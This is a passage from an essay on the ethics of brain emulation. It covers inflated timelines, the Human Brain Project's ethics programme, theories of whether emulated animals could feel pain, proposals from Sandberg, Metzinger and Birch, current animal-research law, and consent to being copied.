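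The date could matter for laws that are meant to last. A parliament that expected emulated people in 2065 might create a legal status for "electronic persons" in 2030, and companies could spend the next 35 years trying to use it to shift liability onto ordinary software. A safer law would leave responsibility with makers and owners until a particular kind of system had passed tests that no existing system can pass. Even if a human emulation were answerable for its own conduct, its builders would keep some responsibility. If they had got the rules of its neurons slightly wrong and it behaved as if drunk, they would be at least partly at fault.

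The critics' argument is weaker if they mean that governments already give too much attention to future minds. Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international governmental organisation that had a plan for digital minds in 2025.

### Stating results and dates accurately

The duty to describe results accurately applies now, no matter when artificial brains might arrive. Nordmann and Rip observed that scientists have little incentive to check one another's promises, and that no institution holds them accountable for their claims. They wanted "responsible representation" from the media and university press offices as well as from scientists. Start-ups should meet the same standard, as the dispute over Eon's "uploaded" fly shows.

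An overly optimistic date can harm people who rely on it. A funder may pass over a project that would have worked. Someone who is dying may pay to have their brain preserved because they think revival is a few decades away. Patients may share their records with a project that can't do what it promised, and then be less willing to help the next one.

Corrections also spread more slowly than promises. In *Richard Walker, Human Brain Project*, Greguric (2017) published a 2015 interview with the project's official spokesman. Her introduction still said that Markram's team could build a functional artificial human brain "as soon as 2020", more than two years after the project's directors had voted to dissolve his executive committee. Walker told her that the project would achieve its goal by 2023, but in the same answer he said that the maps would still be incomplete and that the result would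 not faithfully represent every aspect of the brain. Readers who remembered only the date would have had a very different idea of the project from those who remembered the whole answer.

The usual defence of bold promises is that science needs money and cautious people don't get funded. Lucivero and colleagues agree that researchers often shape their promises to attract support and funding, and O'Leary suspected the Human Brain Project of doing this. The project did produce some good work, so a bold promise can pay for useful science.

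Exaggerating the chance of success mainly benefits whoever does it first. Suppose two teams each have a 20 percent chance of success, but one says 20 percent and the other says 40. A funder who has learned to halve every claim will read these as 10 and 20, so the honest team loses and has a reason to say 40 next year. Eventually, funders can't learn anything from the stated odds. Individual scientists can't easily fix this, but funders can, by paying in stages and specifying the results required for the next payment.

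A goal can be ambitious without having a misleading date. "A mouse connectome in five years for $100 million" would be a much better claim if it came with a probability, a list of the methods that have to work together, and an early test, such as the pilot sample in Marblestone and Payne's proposal.

### Emulation or other neuroscience?

Money for emulation could otherwise pay for research on Parkinson's disease or depression, so it matters how much of a project's value depends on achieving emulation. Better proofreading software helps anyone who studies brain circuits, even if emulation fails. A complete human connectome would also teach neuroscientists a great deal, but at Schons's estimate of $100 billion it would cost more than a hundred times what the Human Brain Project received. That seems hard to justify without the benefits of emulation, which have to be discounted by the chance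 that it fails.

The falling cost of brain mapping is another reason to wait before buying the largest maps. If the cost keeps halving every five years, a mouse map that would have cost $8 billion with 2023 methods would cost $2 billion in 2033. But the cost will keep falling only if someone pays for better methods. For now, the best use of emulation money is therefore work on new methods and small animals, which is relatively cheap and will show whether the larger plan can work.

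A single large project can crowd out other research, as the Human Brain Project did when it cut cognitive neuroscience. Spreading the same money over many small units, as Collingridge preferred, would have reduced the damage from one committee's mistake.

### Ethics inside the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project tried to take responsibility early by running a Society and Ethics Programme from the beginning. Walker described the programme's work to Greguric in some detail. His account gives the project's own view, so it is better evidence of the programme's aims than of how well it met them.

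An ethics committee checked that researchers obeyed the law. It left decisions to local committees in countries with clear rules. For data from China, it tried to make sure the work met European standards. The Foresight Lab at King's College London talked to people about possible consequences and tried to identify problems in advance. Another committee, on ethical, legal and social questions, included scientists, lawyers, and religious and non-religious members.

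The most concrete measure protected medical records. If a researcher wanted to know the size of the hippocampus in patients who had trouble walking, the system sent the question to each hospital. The hospital searched its own records and returned only statistics, which the project combined. A hospital with only one or a few such patients refused to answer, because the statistics could have identified those patients. Walker admitted a determined expert might still recover someone's data under special conditions. He also thought obeying the law wasn't enough, and pointed to a British scheme for pooling hospital data that was legal but collapsed when patients objected.

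He was much less confident about military use. The project had promised not to work directly with military organisations and had set up a working group on "dual use" (civilian research that also has military applications). When asked how the project would prevent misuse, he said, "You can't prevent it." He thought the scientists' role was to warn the public, who could then decide collectively what to ban, as countries have done with biological and chemical weapons.

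He expected dual use to become a pressing issue in five to ten years, "so we have time". He also thought there was time to deal with the economic effects of brain-like computers, which he expected to take twenty years to appear. If rules take twenty years to make, rules on dual use would come too late even if work on them began today, and work on rules for the economic effects would have to start now.

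Walker named privacy, dual use and employment as the main ethical issues, but not the project's own deadline, which was probably its most questionable public claim. It took the 2014 protest letter and an outside committee to change the project's course.

Genus and Stirling make a broader criticism of "responsible innovation", the approach that the EU adopted across its research funding. They write that public engagement tends to stay at the margins, while the key commitments are made elsewhere and often earlier. Participants end up discussing how to carry out a plan that somebody else has chosen. This description fits much of what Walker said, though Genus and Stirling weren't writing about the Human Brain Project in particular. His programme could ask patients how the project should handle their records, but by then the EU had already chosen a billion-euro brain simulation over whatever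 else those patients might have wanted.

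## How should researchers treat artificial brains that might have experiences?

The ethical issues Walker named all concern people outside the model, such as patients and workers, but the model itself might also matter if it could feel anything. That question will come up long before anyone emulates a human brain. Emulations of flies and zebrafish should come first, perhaps within a decade, and biologists already transplant human brain tissue into rats. Builders will also produce many failed emulations of each animal before one succeeds, and Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues of the work.

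The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, calls a being sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it is sentient and is rich enough to help people design precautions. He counts adult insects and all adult vertebrates as candidates, but the worm only as a priority for investigation. He thinks a neuron-by-neuron emulation of a fly or a mouse would also be a candidate if it behaved in the ways that made the animal one. Eon's virtual fly, which can't learn, would probably fail this test.

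### Could a running model feel anything?

Functionalists think that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. If they are right, a faithful emulation of a mouse would feel what a mouse feels, but a simulation that only matched the mouse's outputs might feel nothing. Many specialists lean towards functionalism, since those in Caviola and Saad's survey ranked brain simulations as the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience.

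In *Can computers think?*, the philosopher John Searle argued against the view that the right program is enough for a mind. If it were, he wrote, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills could have one. He also pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. A functionalist can answer that a simulated calculator really does add. No experiment has settled whether pain is more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or more like addition, which it does.

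Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason for doubt. Its best-known defender is the neuroscientist Christof Koch. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a whole. Its measure, Φ (phi), is roughly what the system loses when someone cuts it at its weakest point. In the earlier ring of three neurons, from A to B to C and back to A, any cut breaks the loop, so Φ is above zero. Without the connection from C to A, nothing flows back, so Φ is zero.

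Φ depends on the hardware, whatever the software represents. A processor that simulates the ring still has a processor's wiring, with the same few circuits simulating each neuron in turn. Koch concludes that an ordinary computer would feel next to nothing even while running a perfect emulation of a human brain. A machine with a separate physical circuit for every neuron might be different. Most large neuromorphic chips don't have separate circuits, since each core also works through its neurons in turn. Many neuroscientists reject the theory. It implies that a big enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, which Tononi accepts and his critics treat as a refutation.

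Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, ties experience to life. He argues that brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and that feelings come from how brains predict and regulate things like heartbeat, temperature and body chemistry. He thinks this makes conscious software unlikely but doesn't prove it impossible. An engineer could give the emulation a simulated body with a simulated metabolism, but simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated metabolism may likewise not produce feelings.

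| View | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Machine with one physical circuit per neuron | Living brain tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Could feel, if it has the right organisation | Same | Same |
| Integrated information theory | Next to nothing | Could feel | Could feel |
| Experience requires life | Probably not | Probably not | Could feel |

The disagreement is sharpest over ordinary computers, which is where nearly all brain models run.

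### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for functionalism comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace one of a patient's neurons with a tiny chip that receives and sends the same signals, then replace the others one by one. Her behaviour never changes, because at every stage the rest of her brain gets the signals it would have got anyway.

If she feels nothing at the end, her experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron took her from a full mental life to none. If it faded, then halfway through she has a faint headache but sincerely insists that it is splitting, although nothing is wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that her experience stays.

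The most serious reply is that her reports can't be evidence either way. In the thought experiment, the chips preserve every signal, including the ones that move her mouth, so she would describe the same headache whether or not she still had it. Someone who accepts integrated information theory can say that her experience faded and she couldn't notice. That view is strange but not contradictory. It's also unclear whether such chips could exist. Neurons respond to hormones, temperature and drifting peptides as well as to spikes, and perhaps only a living cell could do everything a neuron does.

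Even if the argument works, it ends with billions of chips connected as the neurons were. A software emulation needs one more step, in which a computer replaces the chips and calculates all their signals. According to integrated information theory, experience would not survive that step. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that living material matters for its own sake, but a weaker reason to think that a program on a supercomputer could feel.

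Better measurements won't soon settle whether an artificial brain has experiences. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify trusting a measurement of it, and that predictions valid for human brains might not hold for machines.

### Treating the emulation as the animal

Suppose a drug company has a faithful mouse emulation and wants to test a new painkiller. The usual experiment would put 40 live mice in pain for ten minutes each. Copies of the emulation cost little, so the company plans 10,000 ten-minute runs at varied doses. (These numbers are invented.) Drugs such as morphine work by attaching to receptors, which point neurons don't have, so the emulation would need a more detailed model. That model would reproduce much of the chemistry of pain, which would make it harder to dismiss as a mere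 calculation.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals, under which researchers should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the original animal and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says he favors caution because he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. He thinks that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* holds that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. This premise supports Sandberg's view because it implies that being made of silicon is not in itself a reason for worse treatment.

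A laboratory that followed Sandberg would presumably put the study through the same ethical review as one on live mice, and would give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* also suggests giving it a decent quality of life, perhaps including a virtual world that isn't too boring. But most of these measures wouldn't help the drug company, which is testing a virtual painkiller and needs pain to measure its effect. All the company can do is justify the pain and keep it short.

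The main difficulty with the principle is that a mouse can't be copied, and nothing in the comparison with a mouse determines how many copies are too many. The live experiment involves 40 × 10 = 400 minutes of pain. The emulated one involves 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 minutes, or about 69 days, which could all pass in an afternoon on enough machines. If p is the chance that the emulation feels pain as a mouse does, switching to the emulation reduces the expected amount of pain only when

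p × 100,000 < 400,

which means p has to be below 0.4 percent. Someone who gave functionalism even a 20 percent chance of being right would expect the switch to cause 50 times as much pain as it prevented.

The company controls the number of runs. If it needs only the first minute of each, 400 runs would add up to 400 minutes, no more than the live experiment even if the emulation certainly feels pain. Philosophers disagree about whether running exactly the same computation twice produces twice the experience, but the company has no reason to repeat an identical run, since the result would be the same.

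If researchers treat an emulation the way they treat the animal it copies, any failings in the animal's treatment carry over to the emulation. Birch raises this objection to a similar proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who would give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Under her proposal, the AI would have no legal protection in a country that gives none to laboratory rats.

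### A ban until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He had already recommended a moratorium in *Should we fear* (2018).

Metzinger starts from the premise that nobody should risk adding to the suffering in the world without very good reasons. Artificial suffering could be vast, because machines might one day far outnumber people, and it could be irreversible. No one can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to all kinds of hardware. Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without understanding it. He also thinks commercial pressure makes a ban more urgent, since a company might find that a system learns faster if it suffers. His proposed ban would come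 with a duty to fund research on artificial suffering, and the results could end the ban early or extend it past 2050.

Metzinger names four conditions that he considers necessary for suffering:

- the system is conscious;
- it has a conscious model of itself, so that the pain is *its* pain;
- some of its states feel bad and it wants them to stop;
- it can't step back and see those states as mere representations.

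If engineers can block any one of these, the system can't suffer. This idea is promising for AI built from scratch, but much less helpful for an emulation, which is meant to include whatever the mouse has.

The drug company would therefore have to wait, and so would anyone trying to run a complete fly or zebrafish brain if there was a known risk that it would be conscious. Researchers could presumably still map preserved tissue, because that doesn't involve running a brain. If the surveyed neuroscientists are right, a ban until 2050 would block few complete artificial mouse brains (their median date for one is 2065), but it would delay the small-animal work that is supposed to show how to build them. The ban covers "post-biotic" systems, so it appears to exclude brain tissue in a dish.

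The usual objection is that a ban goes too far because it would give up knowledge and possibly a replacement for a great many live animals. Birch doesn't rule out a moratorium, but he thinks its scope is badly drawn. A ban on *knowingly* risking consciousness would miss most AI researchers, who don't believe they are risking it. A ban limited to the clearest routes to sentience would include tiny emulated nervous systems but leave out large language models. That omission matters for AI policy, but it doesn't justify exempting the mouse, which any sensible ban would include.

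*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. If Seth is right that consciousness depends on life, talk of suffering machines may be a mistake, but a real chance that he is wrong is enough to justify precaution. A more awkward problem, which Metzinger concedes, is that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be what first creates it. The specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey only slightly favoured a moratorium until 2040.

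### Precautions in proportion

Birch would let the work continue under a licence. He starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity causing it is indefensible or if the precautions against it are less than proportionate. He thinks it is negligent to make decisions about a sentience candidate without asking which precautions would be proportionate.

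He doesn't want experts to answer that alone, because it depends on values as well as facts. He proposes a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens, who would spend about six days judging a proposed measure by four tests. They would ask whether it is permissible in principle, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether it imposes more of a burden than is reasonably necessary, and whether it is consistent with how society handles similar risks. Scientists would supply the estimates, and the citizens would decide what level of risk is acceptable.

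A panel like that would set policy for a whole field, and the drug company would have to follow the resulting code of practice. Birch tentatively suggests what the code might require. The company would have to write a rationale that weighs the benefits against the risks, submit it to an independent panel, and disclose how many emulations it was creating and of what kind. It would also have to publish at once any behaviour that counts as a sign of sentience in animals, such as tending a wound or avoiding a place where something painful happened. Reviewers would need to ask how the model came to behave this way, because licking a paw would be weak evidence of pain if the modellers had tuned the model until it did so.

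Under such a code, the company would probably get permission for something like the 400 short runs, but would have to argue hard for the 10,000. The consistency test supports this prediction, because review boards already allow some painful experiments on live mice when the expected benefit is large enough.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review, notes that the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering gives no guidance when nobody knows what can suffer, so its application depends mostly on which beings count as candidates for sentience. Flies are candidates, and copies of an emulated fly could outnumber even the many living ones. If each has some moral claim, people, including patients waiting for a better painkiller, might have to give up a lot for beings that may feel nothing. Birch would leave the decision to a citizens' panel, which could refuse that sacrifice, but another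 panel could reach the opposite verdict on the same evidence.

His approach still looks the most workable of the three for a mouse emulation, provided the code counts the number of runs and their duration as well as the number of models. Metzinger's ban makes more sense for a project that would cause large-scale suffering without a medical purpose.

### What the rules cover in 2026

No animal-research law appears to cover software. The United Kingdom's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act protects living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, and the EU's directive on laboratory animals has much the same scope. An emulated mouse isn't alive, so the company wouldn't need a licence to run it 400 times or 10,000 times. The EU directive also requires scientists to replace live animals wherever they can, so under that rule the emulation would count as an improvement. Neither law protects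 flies, so treating an emulated fly exactly like a real one would give it no legal protection either. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover mice bred for research, though the rules for much federally funded work do.

Caviola and Saad point out that the EU's AI Act and the main international declarations on AI don't mention digital minds.

Brain organoids get slightly more attention. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, said in 2021 that they did not need specialised review because there was no biological evidence that they were conscious or felt pain. It asked researchers to watch for problems as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together. A committee of the US National Academies reached a similar view that year. In November 2025, organoid researchers, ethicists and patient advocates met at Asilomar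 in California to discuss the field's ethics, but set no binding rules.

Those judgements seem reasonable for today's organoids, which are small and have little or no sensory input. But nobody has agreed what would change those judgements. The law professor Hank Greely, whose work Discover Magazine describes, notes that an organoid has no body to express pain with, so the signs people look for in animals are missing. Birch suggests a physical test, under which an organoid would be a sentience candidate if it developed a working brainstem that regulated arousal and produced cycles of sleep and waking, or had an artificial equivalent. Researchers would then need ethical review like that used for sentient animals, and governments might ban that type of organoid without banning the rest.

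This threshold is useful because a laboratory could check for it, but it may come too late if some experience needs only cortex. Using organoids to spare animals carries the same risk as using emulations. Scientists could end up replacing one sentient being with another, as Birch said in Species Unite's *Jonathan Birch*.

### Consent to being copied

A human emulation that worked could say what it felt, but an early one might not work well enough to do so. Birch describes the case of Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation and was presumed unconscious by clinicians. She later reported that the suction through her mouth had hurt and frightened her, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it. A faulty emulation could also suffer without being able to say so, and with no prospect of recovery. Sandberg told Live Science that its makers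 would have a duty of care and might not be allowed to switch it off. He left open whether they could store it and try again.

Consent to brain emulation is difficult even if the technology works. Scanning would most likely destroy the original brain, which Sandberg compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Anyone who agreed to it would need to know that experts disagree about whether the person scanned would wake up as the emulation or die and leave a copy behind. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the second possibility would be catastrophic.

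A person's consent before a scan also can't settle everything for the emulation made from it. Volunteers in medical research can normally withdraw at any time. Suppose a woman agrees before her scan that researchers may run painful experiments on her emulation and restore it from a backup afterwards. The emulation remembers agreeing, but if it then asks them to stop, its refusal should count for more than her earlier consent because it is the one in pain. Sandberg raises the related case of an emulation that volunteers for a lethal experiment because a backup exists. Current standards for self-experimentation would forbid this, though he notes that those standards have changed before.

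Existing law gives a brain emulation almost no protection. No jurisdiction recognises it as a legal person, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws against granting personhood to artificial intelligence, which a court might well apply to an emulation. The EU's data protection law doesn't cover the dead, so it might not protect a scan made after its donor's death. Gizmodo's report of Sandberg's talk mentions disputes over the ownership of brain scans, illegal copies, and the question of whether an emulation has a right to run at the speed of ordinary life so that it can talk to people.

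Legal recognition would also create problems. If a person with a mortgage and a spouse becomes three emulations, lawmakers would have to decide who owes the debt, who is married, and whether all three can vote. If every copy could vote, anyone who could afford enough copies could win an election. These questions can be settled later, but brain donors need a consent form now. It should let them specify whether researchers may run a model of their brain, how many copies researchers may make, who can stop them, and what should happen to a version that comes out damaged.

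The first human emulation will probably be a generic one built from many people's data, so there may be no single donor to ask for consent. In that case, it would need an independent guardian, as a child without parents does, appointed before anyone switched it on.
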